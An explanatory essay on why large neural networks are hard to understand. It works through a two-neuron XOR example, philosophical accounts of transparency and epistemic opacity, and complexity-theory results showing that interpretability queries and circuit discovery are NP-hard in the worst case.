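# Understanding large neural networks in principle and in practice

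## What is known about a large neural network, and what is not?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. It depends on numbers that a computer adjusts until the function does some task well. Such networks underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT, image generators, and the programs that play Go better than any human. The largest now contain more than a trillion of these numbers. Anyone with a copy of a network can read all its numbers and repeat every step of the arithmetic, but nobody, including the people who built it, can fully explain how it produces its answers. Its builders wrote the procedure that set the numbers instead of choosing them by hand.

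### Neurons, layers and training

The units go by the name of neurons, after a simplified model of the nerve cell that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published in 1943. The biology has since dropped out: language-processing networks no longer draw on it, as Jurafsky and Martin point out in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2024). A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed function f. For inputs x1 and x2, weights w1 and w2, and bias b:

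z = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b, and a = f(z)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation. The Stanford teaching text *Neural Networks and Neural Language Models* gives three popular choices for f. The simplest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves all other numbers unchanged: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

The network's parameters are its weights and biases, though in everyday use "the weights" means both. The parameters stay fixed after training, whereas the activations change with every input.

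Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The layers between the input and the final output are called "hidden" only because their values do not appear in the output. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, a Chinese language model from July 2026, has 93 layers. Large language models also contain attention layers, which carry information from one position in a text to another, but these too only do arithmetic with trained parameters.

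A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 160,000 of them in Kimi K3). The software converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through the layers. The final output is a probability for each token in the vocabulary, estimating how likely it is to come next. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

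Training sets the parameters, which usually start out random. In a method called gradient descent, the training program runs the network on an example, measures the error, works out whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the error, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. For a language model, the error is large when the network gave a low probability to the token that came next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into two stages. In pre-training, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones.

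### A network with two hidden neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, each either 0 or 1, and has to output 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR, and is a standard teaching example from the textbook *Deep Learning* by Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville. *Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025) explains that a purely linear model fails at XOR because no single straight line separates the two cases that should give 1 from the two that should give 0.

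Simple addition also shows that a linear model cannot compute XOR. The model outputs w1·x1 + w2·x2 + b. Its outputs for "only the first on" and "only the second on" add up to w1 + w2 + 2b, and so do its outputs for "both off" and "both on". XOR requires the first total to be 2 and the second to be 0.

Two hidden neurons with ReLU are enough to get round this:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
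- output = h1 − 2·h2

| x1 | x2 | h1 | x1 + x2 − 1 | h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The neuron h1 counts how many inputs are on. The neuron h2 stays at zero unless both are on. The output is the count, minus 2 when both inputs are on. ReLU changes a number only in the top row, where it turns −1 into 0. Without it, the output there would be 2 instead of the correct 0.

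This network has nine parameters: six weights and three biases (two of the biases are zero). A reader who has followed the table knows what each neuron does and why the answer is right, and could predict that changing the −2 to −1 would wrongly make the output for "both on" 1.

### The code, the weights and the reasons

A person can know the code that trained a large neural network without knowing the resulting weights, and can know both without knowing why those weights produce a given behaviour.

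The code is well understood. Lillicrap and Kording (2019) observe in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines can define a network able to learn to recognise objects, and that students learn to understand those lines in ordinary courses. Language models need only a little more code. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line Python program that trains and runs a small GPT, the type of model behind ChatGPT. He writes in *microgpt* that the file contains the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". Willison (2025) reports in *nanochat* that an earlier Karpathy project has about 8,000 lines. It adds a chat interface and can produce a model able to hold a conversation for about $100.

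Understanding the code, however, is not quite the same as understanding training. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) stresses that designers with full access to the learning process may still not know how the network learns. One of its examples is "grokking", in which a network memorises its training examples and, after much further training, begins to get new ones right. Reading the training code does not reveal that this will happen.

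Some developers keep a model's weights secret, while others release "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone may download. The weights alone do not reveal how the developer made the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Some releases are fuller. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), the developers published the weights, training code, configurations and data mixtures for Instella-MoE, a language model with 16 billion parameters. Almost everything about such a model and how it was made is public.

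It is not fully known why a large network produces a particular output. Lillicrap and Kording, who study both artificial networks and brains, had access to every weight and operation of image classifiers and Go programs, but wrote that they could not say how such a network tells a cat from a dog or prefers one move to another. Gyges, in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, discusses a chatbot that wrote a poem about bees in trochaic hexameter. Part of the explanation is easy, since the user asked for the poem and the training data contained poems, bees and poems about bees. It is harder to explain how the matrices of numbers inside the model produced this poem, because each word depends on every word of the request, the words already written, a small random factor and the contents of the network.

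### A trillion parameters

Reading a trillion parameters at one per second would take about 31,700 years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported in October that the French company Mistral had put a model of that size online. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which would take nearly 89,000 years to read. It uses 104 billion of them for any one token, and reading only those would take about 3,300 years.

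A computer can get through the whole list of weights quickly, but a person who read it all would still have no explanation of the network. In the XOR network, the weight −2 makes sense only to somebody who already knows that h2 signals "both on". A weight in a large model likewise takes its meaning from the neurons it connects. The roles of those neurons depend on thousands of other weights, and training did not require a description of those roles, nor has anybody supplied one.

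There may be no short description of how a large trained network works. Lillicrap and Kording compare noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses, while centuries of instructional books on Go have not produced a comparable set of rules. They suspect that a network good at a complicated task is complicated because the task is. Much of what it has to store, such as the fact that balloons are often red and that clowns hold them, follows from no general principle. But they allow that researchers may one day find an intermediate language that can describe compactly how trained networks work.

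A large network with published weights is understandable in principle, because with unlimited time and computation one could calculate its output for any input and the effect of any change to its parameters. In practice, people can explain only a little of what it does, and they often find out how it will behave by trying it. Even developers often find it hard to predict how and why models acquire abilities and behave as they do, according to a passage of the safety report quoted by Computer Weekly. This makes it hard to check that a model will do what its users want.

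Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, has recovered parts of a few mechanisms. One of them, which Gyges describes, is addition. Some language models appear to represent whole numbers as positions on a circle or helix and to add them by rotation. Such explanations cover a very small share of what these models do. Even so, *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026), an essay on language and algorithms, goes too far in concluding that people who look for explainability will always be disappointed.

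### Black boxes that anyone can look into

Black-box evaluation means judging a model only by its outputs for chosen inputs, which anyone who can use a chatbot can do. White-box access means being able to read and change the model's parameters and activations. For most of the leading commercial models, only the developer has this access.

A second small network shows the difference. Let g1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), let g2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), and let the output be g1 + g2. This network also gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs, so no test with those inputs can distinguish it from the earlier one, even though it compares the inputs and the earlier one counts them. The hidden neurons do distinguish them. When both inputs are on, the activations are 2 and 1 in the counting network and both 0 in the comparing network. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) proves a similar result for a pair of noisy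 networks, which recordings from one internal unit can tell apart in about 17 trials.

The phrase "black box" blurs this distinction. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale, who popularised it in 2015, used it for a system whose inputs and outputs we can observe without being able to tell how one becomes the other, as *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) recounts. Such a system may be too complex for anyone to follow or merely proprietary, a distinction that *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) attributes to the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. A program that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend is proprietary, but its documentation suggests that it is not especially complex, so publishing it would show how it works. Kimi K3 is the opposite case, because its developer has already published the weights and the model is still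 just as hard to understand.

Thomas Fel, who studies vision models, prefers to call a neural network a "glass box". "We can see it, we just don't know what it means yet," he said in the Harvard Gazette's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*.

### Four senses of "distributed" and "modular"

Engineers handle most large machines by dividing them into parts, and this might also help with large neural networks. But people who call a network distributed or modular may mean any of four things.

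A neural network can store concepts in a distributed representation, where each concept corresponds to a pattern of activations across many neurons, and each of those neurons also takes part in the patterns for other concepts. For example, a model might represent the fact that a text is in French through several hundred neurons, most of which are also active for legal prose or cooking recipes. The superposition hypothesis is that networks overlap concepts in this way because they have more concepts to store than neurons.

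In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of separate sub-networks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral, an early open-weight example, uses two at a time, according to *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). Kimi K3 uses 16 out of 896. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. The name "expert" can be misleading, because engineers don't assign each expert a subject.

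Stored at four bits each, the parameters of Kimi K3 would fill about 1.4 terabytes, far more than the memory of one processor, so operators split the model across several. This split is easy to confuse with the division of a mixture-of-experts model into experts, because developers often put different experts on different processors, but they split dense models across many machines too. Splitting a model this way does not change its computation, apart from small rounding effects.

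A product may consist of several models. The safety report distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and filters. The parts of such a system exchange text or other data that a person can often inspect, whereas the neurons inside each model exchange only activations.

A single service can be distributed in all four ways at once. Engineers set the boundaries between experts, processors and models, so they can draw a diagram of them. They have no such diagram of which neurons take part in which concept, because gradient descent determines that.

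## What would count as understanding a network?

A diagram of which neurons take part in which concept would be useful, but someone who had it might still not understand the network. Philosophers and computer scientists have offered several accounts of what understanding requires, mostly for simpler statistical models or computer simulations. The XOR network and a large language model such as Kimi K3 are good test cases because one is about as small as a useful network can be and the other is among the largest.

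### Following the calculation and knowing the parts

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Zachary Lipton, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model is simulatable if a person can take an input and the parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A training method is algorithmically transparent if people understand it well enough to prove, for example, that it will settle on a single solution.

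The XOR network is easy to simulate because one row of its table takes about half a dozen steps. Lipton does not say how long is reasonable, but he argues that the limits of human thought narrow the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. Kimi K3 falls well outside that range. A person working at one step per second completes 3,600 steps in an hour, while a single token takes about 104 billion multiplications, 29 million times as many. The obstacle is size rather than neural networks as such. Lipton points out that a very large linear model or a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network.

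The XOR network is also decomposable, since h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 signals that both are. But its individual weights are less informative than they look. If we multiply everything that goes into h2 by 10, so that h2 = ReLU(10·x1 + 10·x2 − 10), and change the −2 in the output to −0.2, we have changed four of the nine parameters, but the network still computes the same function. Lipton similarly warns that in a linear model, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age or weak immunity. In a large language model, the input tokens are readable, but most of the parameters and activations have no known interpretation.

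Algorithmic transparency is hard to get even with two neurons. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Suppose gradient descent has to find the weights of the XOR network, and both hidden neurons start with weights of −1 and a bias of −1. Both then output 0 for all four inputs. No small change to their weights affects the error, so gradient descent never moves them, and the network can only learn to give the same answer for every input. From a better starting point, it may arrive at the counting network or the comparing one. A person can work out which starting points fail and why when there are only two neurons, but nobody can do that for a large language model.

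### Steps that nobody can follow

In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, the philosopher of science Paul Humphreys (2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". The process is essentially opaque to the person if their nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys had in mind computer simulations, which carry out too many calculations for any group of people to examine.

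By this definition, the XOR network is opaque to a newcomer until they have followed the table. Kimi K3 is essentially opaque to human beings, at least if every multiplication is relevant, because nobody lives long enough to go through the steps for one token. It might not be opaque to a being with a much longer life and a better memory.

Humphreys distrusts talk of what people could do "in principle". He calls it a fantasy to imagine a computer that works out every state instantly, and he objects to the claim that people without computers could in principle do whatever a simulation does. That claim imagines a person with unlimited time, who would not be much like a real person. He does accept such idealisations for showing that some knowledge is impossible, which is how they are used in proofs that certain networks are too hard to explain.

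The definition depends heavily on the word "relevant". Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, objected that Humphreys never made clear which elements are relevant and that either answer causes trouble. If the elements are large, there are few of them and a scientist can know something about each. If they are as small as single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that each one matters. Kimi K3 illustrates both cases. It has 93 layers, and software can record the output of each. It also performs billions of multiplications per token, and hardly anyone would want to know about a particular one.

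Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* also defends the view that opacity comes in degrees. Beisbart's definition also has the advantage that people can make a network less opaque without learning every step. Learning every step might not help much anyway. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagines a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water and asks how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in the mountain of tape it would produce.

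### Knowing which algorithm a network runs

The philosopher Kathleen Creel looks for understanding at a higher level than single steps. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, she writes that people have functional transparency if they know which algorithm a program carries out, structural transparency if they know how its code does so, and run transparency if they know what happened on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. For instance, cosmic rays can flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope's equipment, and nobody could discover that error by reading the code. Creel holds that people can have any one of these kinds of transparency without the other two.

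She argues, against both Lipton and Humphreys, that a person who traces the calculation for one input learns about that input and not about the program. The XOR network has only four possible inputs, so a reader can trace them all. A language model with a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens has about four quadrillion possible three-token prompts. To know how it handles them, people would need to know how its parts work together.

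A calculation can be too long for anyone to follow even when its algorithm is well understood, as with the computer proof of the four colour theorem. The theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1977 with a program that checked 1,834 cases and ran for more than a month. No one can go through all its steps. But Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, point out that Appel and Haken knew exactly what the program did, and could in principle have said at any moment which case it was checking and how far it had got. Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network that has learned from examples to recognise which diagrams can be coloured with four colours. It has never made a mistake and approves all 1,834 cases in about a minute, but nobody could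 say how it judged any of them.

A large language model has both problems. Its calculations are too long to follow, and people do not know the algorithm it uses, although they know the one that trains it. Run transparency is fairly easy to get for whoever operates the model, because software can record the tokens, random choices and activations.

Philosophers disagree about structural transparency. Creel accepts that, at least in smaller networks, tracing the activations shows in one sense how the code carries out the algorithm. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, replies that if nobody knows which algorithm a network has learned, nobody knows how the weights carry it out. Duede seems to be right about large models, because a list of activations shows what each neuron did but not what that contributed.

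### What a large network has in principle and lacks in practice

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli distinguishes three grades of access to a system. A system is tractable if it consists entirely of operations a computer can carry out, which is true of every working program. It is intelligible if people can inspect and make sense of its parts, and fathomable if a person can take in the whole of it at once. Simple linear regression is all three, while a long list of rules is tractable and intelligible but not fathomable. Zerilli classifies both deep networks and human beings as only tractable.

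He explains the difference mainly by linearity: a linear model stays intelligible however large it grows, because each input contributes separately. The XOR network shows that a non-linear model can still be intelligible. The difficulty comes from combining non-linearity with great size, as Zerilli's description of deep networks also implies. He calls their opacity "in principle", but his reason is that people cannot in practice disentangle the effects of so many interacting inputs. This human limit leaves open what someone with unlimited time could extract from the weights.

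The table below applies all these standards to the XOR network and to a large language model with published weights. "In principle" means with unlimited time and computation.

| Standard | XOR network | Large language model, in principle | Large language model, in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | yes | yes | no |
| Decomposability | yes | not known | for small parts |
| Algorithmic transparency | partly | not known | no |
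| Freedom from epistemic opacity | yes | yes, but not for a being with a human lifespan | no |
| Functional transparency | yes | not known | for a few tasks |
| Structural transparency | yes | not known | for a few tasks |
| Run transparency | yes | yes | largely, for the operator |
| Tractability | yes | yes | yes |
| Intelligibility | yes | not known | for small parts |
| Fathomability | yes | no, since more time does not enlarge human memory | no |

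Most of the "not known" entries have the same cause. Someone with unlimited time could carry out every step of the calculation, but the steps might not amount to an algorithm that can be described more briefly than by listing the weights.

### Does a network have to compress before anyone can understand it?

Lillicrap and Kording doubt that such a shorter statement exists. They start from the premise that, so far at least, people have meaningfully understood only what they can describe compactly. The training code meets that standard, but the trained network probably doesn't, because it has to store so much about the world, and versions that leave much of that out tend to perform badly. They conclude that people should expect to understand a network's learning process better than the trained network, and they give neuroscientists the same advice about brains.

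Lillicrap and Kording based their argument partly on attempts to shrink networks. In 2019, image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, could not easily be compressed below about 100,000 parameters. A person could read that many numbers in about 28 hours, at one per second, and would still not understand the classifier. Lillicrap and Kording also set a demanding test. A useful description of a trained network should let a programmer write a powerful network without training it. A person can write the XOR network by hand, but no description of a large language model comes close to passing this test.

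Lillicrap and Kording consider the objection that temperature and pressure describe a gas well enough to predict and control it, even though nobody can list the state of every atom. They reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, whereas each cell in a brain may be unique and carry effects of the animal's whole life. The weights of a trained network are not interchangeable either.

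Even so, people may be able to understand a network that does not compress. A dictionary compresses poorly, because the meaning of one word seldom follows from the meaning of another, but anybody who can use a dictionary understands how it works, since the rule for finding an entry fits in one sentence. A language model might similarly store millions of unrelated facts and retrieve them with a handful of mechanisms. Lillicrap and Kording also separate compact principles from incompressible data, but they look for the principles in the training procedure. Their argument does not rule out compact principles in the trained network itself, and the rotation that some models appear to use for addition may be one.

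An explanation can also be incomplete, or even partly false. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, observes that scientists often understand the world through idealisations that aren't literally true, and argues that people can understand opaque models in the same way. Lillicrap and Kording partly agree. They accept that a rough model of how the brain moves the eyes could have practical uses, but deny that such a model could do the brain's job in a complicated environment.

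However, the details that a description omits can matter. "The output is the number of inputs that are on" describes the XOR network correctly in three cases out of four, but the case it gets wrong is the reason the network needs h2. Lillicrap and Kording expect a similar problem on a large scale, where any short list of rules for Go would leave out a lot of information about how to play better. A rough explanation may be enough to understand why a model usually translates well, but it is not enough to rule out a rare and dangerous response. The compression argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that any short description could replace the whole network, but a much weaker reason to doubt that particular questions about the network have short answers.

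### Explanations that nobody understands

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that people already have explanations of neural networks, because four of the best-known accounts of explanation in the philosophy of science apply to networks unchanged.

Their example is an 18-layer network that grades the density of breast tissue in mammograms and, in a clinic, agreed with expert assessments 90% of the time. On an account that goes back to the philosopher Carl Hempel, explaining an event means deducing it from a law and particular facts. Here the facts include the numbers that make up the image. The weights, the connections and the rule of choosing the most probable category serve as the law, and the grade follows from the law and the facts. A statistical version of the account explains why the network is usually right by citing its training procedure and data.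 Of the other two accounts, one requires a description of causes and the other a description of parts and their activities. Describing the signals that pass between neurons and layers meets both requirements.

None of these accounts limits how long an explanation can be. A deduction with 104 billion premises is still a deduction, so a more complicated network is no less explainable than a simple one. But complexity can prevent understanding, which also depends on the person. For example, an engineer may follow an explanation that is useless to a radiologist.

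Páez takes the opposite view, that traditional explanations of opaque models are mostly impossible. One of his reasons, that training involves randomness, is not very convincing, because the weights stay fixed after training and a computer with access to them can repeat the calculation behind any recorded output. He also argues that people cannot understand a particular decision by examining all the weights, but Erasmus and colleagues would agree. The two sides differ mainly over whether to call a list of the weights an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues admit that their usage requires them to accept many unsatisfying explanations. For a language model, fully deducing an output amounts to running the model again, which people can do without understanding it.

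Their positive proposal is more useful. They define interpretation as turning one explanation into another that people find easier to understand. One way to do this is to cover fewer cases. For example, the comparing network from the previous section computes the absolute difference between its inputs, |x1 − x2|. When the first input is larger, this equals x1 − x2, a simpler formula that is exact for those cases.

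Another way is to approximate the network with a simpler function whose outputs stay close to the network's, for instance by making the average squared difference small. This can fail badly, as it does for the XOR network. The linear function closest to XOR on the four inputs is the constant 0.5, which is easy to understand but contains no information about how the network works. Even a clear approximation needs checking against the network before anyone relies on it.

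### A short recipe with unpredictable results

Lillicrap and Kording assume that learning is easier to understand than what it produces. But the consequences of a short rule can be very hard to foresee. Biologists have used the rule "replace x by 4x(1 − x)" as a simple model of how a population changes from one generation to the next. After ten steps, a starting value of 0.51 leads to about 0.53, while 0.52 leads to about 0.996.

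This example comes from *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (June 2026), in which the philosophers Joachim Stein and Eric Raidl argue that training a neural network is a complex system in the sense used in the natural sciences. By "learning opacity" they mean that researchers do not understand how the weights develop or the phenomena that appear during training.

They trace this opacity to three properties of training. First, training is sensitive to how researchers choose the starting weights, which they usually draw at random from a probability distribution. In one experiment from 2010, changing the distribution changed the error on new examples by up to 12%, and in another, from 2015, the choice of distribution determined whether training worked. Second, training involves feedback, because the adjustment to each weight depends on all the other weights and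 affects their later adjustments. This makes it hard to derive a useful formula for the course of training, so researchers rely on experiments and statistics instead. Third, training is sensitive to the data. Koh and Liang altered one training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the resulting classifier gave different answers on 16 of 30 test images.

All of this holds even when researchers have full access. With the training code, the settings and the data, they have a complete and exact description of the process, whereas a weather forecaster can never measure the atmosphere exactly. In Stein and Raidl's view, they still lack the ability to tell roughly what will happen without running it. People can do this for the XOR network when both hidden neurons start out silent, but experts often cannot do it for networks of realistic size. The recipe for a large model is therefore easy to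 write down and vary, as Lillicrap and Kording say, but it may be no easier to predict than the model it produces.

Stein and Raidl also suggest that some of this opacity may be irreducible, because a method without these three properties would no longer learn in the same way. Their evidence for this is weaker. The experiments on starting weights compared different ways of choosing them, and Stein and Raidl concede that whether such a change is small is a matter of judgement. The experiments show that researchers often fail to anticipate what training will do, not that they always will. People also may not need to follow every weight. Ecologists cannot predict the outcome of each hunt, but they have equations for how predator and prey numbers rise and fall, and Stein and Raidl themselves think that looking for a similarly coarse description of training might be promising.

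## Can it be proved that some networks are too hard to explain?

People may be unable to explain a large network today only because nobody has found the right method. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work a problem requires, can sometimes rule this out. Its theorems cover every possible method, including ones nobody has invented, as long as the question about the network is precise enough for a computer to answer.

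### Turning "hard to understand" into mathematics

Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the input, such as its square or cube. The class P contains the tractable yes-or-no problems. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a program can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time, even if finding the evidence takes much longer. For example, checking that ten named people at a party all know one another is easy, but finding ten such people among the guests can be hard.

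A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it. The hardness results below rest on this assumption or similar ones. When the best answer is too hard to find, a program may still find a good approximation, such as a set at most 10% larger than the smallest one, but for some problems even that is NP-hard.

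An interpretability query is a question with a definite answer about a model, such as "what is the smallest part of this network that gives the same output on this input?" In the XOR network, let a part be a set of hidden neurons, with the other hidden neurons set to 0. When only the second input is on, h1 is 1 and h2 is 0, so h1 alone gives the correct output of 1. A part that gives the correct output on all four inputs must contain both neurons, because h1 alone outputs 2 when both inputs are on, and h2 alone never outputs 1.

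Two neurons have only four subsets, so a person can try them all. A network with 100 components has 2^100 subsets, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and a computer testing a billion per second would need about 40 trillion years to try them all. Proving that the problem is hard requires showing that no fast method works for every network, and a large number of subsets doesn't show that. A list of 100 names has even more possible orders, about 9 × 10^157, but a laptop can sort it almost instantly.

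### Trees, linear models and networks compared

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) used such queries to test the common belief that some kinds of model are easier to interpret than others. They compared three kinds of model whose inputs and outputs are all yes or no. A decision tree looks at one input at a time and follows the matching branch to an answer. A linear model answers "yes" if the weighted total of its inputs reaches a threshold. The third kind is a multilayer network of ReLU neurons.

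Their example is a journal that lets software accept or reject papers. A rejected author might ask for the fewest changes that would get the paper accepted, or for the smallest set of facts about the paper that guarantees rejection whatever else it contains. The author might also ask how many possible papers with certain features the software would accept.

| Query | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
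|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse the answer | tractable | tractable | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of inputs that guarantees the answer | NP-complete | tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Whether a given set of inputs guarantees the answer | tractable | tractable | coNP-complete |
| Number of ways to fill in the other inputs and get a "yes" | tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

A "complete" problem is among the hardest in its class. For problems in coNP, evidence for a "no" answer is easy to check. #P consists of counting problems. Problems in Σ₂ᵖ involve choosing something and then showing that it works in every case, and theorists believe the hardest of them are harder than anything in NP.

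The first query is easy for linear models because each input contributes separately. A program can rank the inputs by how far flipping each one would move the total towards the other answer, then flip them in that order. Multilayer networks have no such ranking, because their neurons can act as logic gates. In the XOR network, h2, which signals "both on", is an AND gate, and ReLU(1 − x) is a NOT gate. A program can therefore quickly turn any logical formula into a network, so a method for answering questions about every network could also be used to answer them about every formula. One such question, whether any setting of the variables makes a formula true, is the best-known NP-complete problem.

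These results hold even for networks with only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues also showed that the first query is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, if the weights do not have too many digits. This result uses a finer classification and a further assumption.

The results for decision trees show that people can understand a model even when a query about it is hard to compute. Finding the smallest set of inputs that guarantees a tree's answer is NP-complete. But anyone can follow the path from the top of the tree to the answer, and the inputs along that path guarantee it, though they may not be the smallest such set. Whether a tree or a linear model is harder to explain also depends on the query. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition of interpretability is the right one, since most definitions refer to people. *Local vs. Global Interpretability*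 (2024) states the criterion more bluntly, counting a model as interpretable if a computer can produce an explanation efficiently and as uninterpretable if producing one is intractable. By that standard, a decision tree is interpretable for some kinds of explanation and uninterpretable for others.

### Looking for circuits inside a network

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) studied queries about which neurons matter, rather than which inputs, in *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*. They defined a sufficient circuit as a set of neurons, with the connections between them, that gives the same output as the whole network. They proved that finding the smallest one is NP-hard, whether the circuit has to match the network on one input or on all inputs.

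One of their proofs uses the party problem. Given a list of guests and who knows whom, a program builds a network with one neuron for each guest, one for each pair who know each other, and two more. It sets the weights so that the network has a sufficient circuit of k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons if and only if k of the guests all know one another. For a party with 100 guests and 1,000 pairs who know each other, the network has 1,102 neurons, and a group of ten guests who all know one another corresponds to a circuit of 57. A fast method for finding small circuits in any network would therefore also quickly solve the party problem, which is NP-hard.

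*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extended the analysis to most of what researchers look for inside networks. The table lists the main results.

| Query | For one input or a given set | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| A circuit of limited size that is sufficient alone | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| A few neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
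| A few neurons that carry over the output for another input when given their activations from it | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| A few neurons, at least one of which is in every sufficient circuit | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Whether the output survives the loss of any few neurons from a given group | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| A sufficient circuit with one neuron known to be essential to it | tractable | not known |
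| Neurons that respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others | tractable | not known |

Some hard problems become manageable when one quantity stays small, but Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit remains intractable even if the numbers of layers, inputs and outputs, the sizes of the weights and biases, and the size of the circuit are all small. A network of a million neurons has about 3 × 10^53 sets of ten neurons. The number of steps needed to try them all grows as the tenth power of the network's size, and the power rises with the size of the circuit. The theorem rules out any method that keeps the power fixed as the circuit grows. Checking whether an output survives the loss of a few neurons, by contrast, becomes manageable if the group of neurons in question is small.

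### Is a nearly smallest circuit good enough?

A researcher who wanted to know how a network recognises crocodiles would probably learn as much from a circuit of 60 neurons as from the smallest one, of 57. But Adolfi and colleagues proved in 2024 that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a circuit within any fixed number of neurons of the smallest. If a method always came within five neurons, someone could combine six copies of a network into one large network and run the method on that. The circuit it found would have at most five unnecessary neurons, so in at least one copy it would have none. That part would be a smallest circuit for the original network, and finding one is NP-hard.

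They also ruled out methods that, given more computing time, can find a circuit within any chosen percentage of the smallest one's size. By itself, this leaves open whether some method always finds a circuit at most two or ten times the size of the smallest, which might be enough for many purposes.

The two tractable queries in the table have weaker requirements. Neurons that respond to a concept are easy to find because a program can run the network on the examples and check each neuron separately. To find a sufficient circuit with one essential neuron, a program can put the neurons in any order and look for a point where removing the next one, after all those before it, makes the output wrong. Such a point must exist because the output is right with all neurons present and wrong with none. The program can find one by repeatedly halving the range, which takes only about 20 tests for a million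 neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, but many of them may do nothing useful.

Adolfi and colleagues use this result to explain the mixed record of a popular algorithm for finding circuits. The algorithm removes components one at a time, leaving each one out if the output hardly changes. Because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard queries, but it is well suited to finding circuits with an essential neuron. This would explain why the circuits it finds look convincing on the examples used to find them but often fail on others.

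Size may also be the wrong measure of how hard a circuit is to explain. Listing 57 neurons does not explain what algorithm they carry out, and a large circuit with a regular structure could be easier to describe than a small, irregular one. The theorems concern the search for circuits, and people still have to interpret whatever the search finds.

### Do trained networks behave like the worst case?

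All these theorems describe the worst case. They show that any fast method must fail on some networks, but the networks in the proofs encode party guest lists and logical formulas, and nobody would train them for a practical purpose. A hardness theorem also describes how the work grows across an infinite family of networks, so it cannot show that any one network is too hard to explain. Nobody has proved this about Kimi K3, for instance.

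Adolfi and colleagues did prove a slightly stronger result. Under standard assumptions, every polynomial-time method is wrong on more than a small number of cases, so there are more than a few hard networks. But trained networks make up a tiny share of all possible networks, and every one of them could still be easy to explain.

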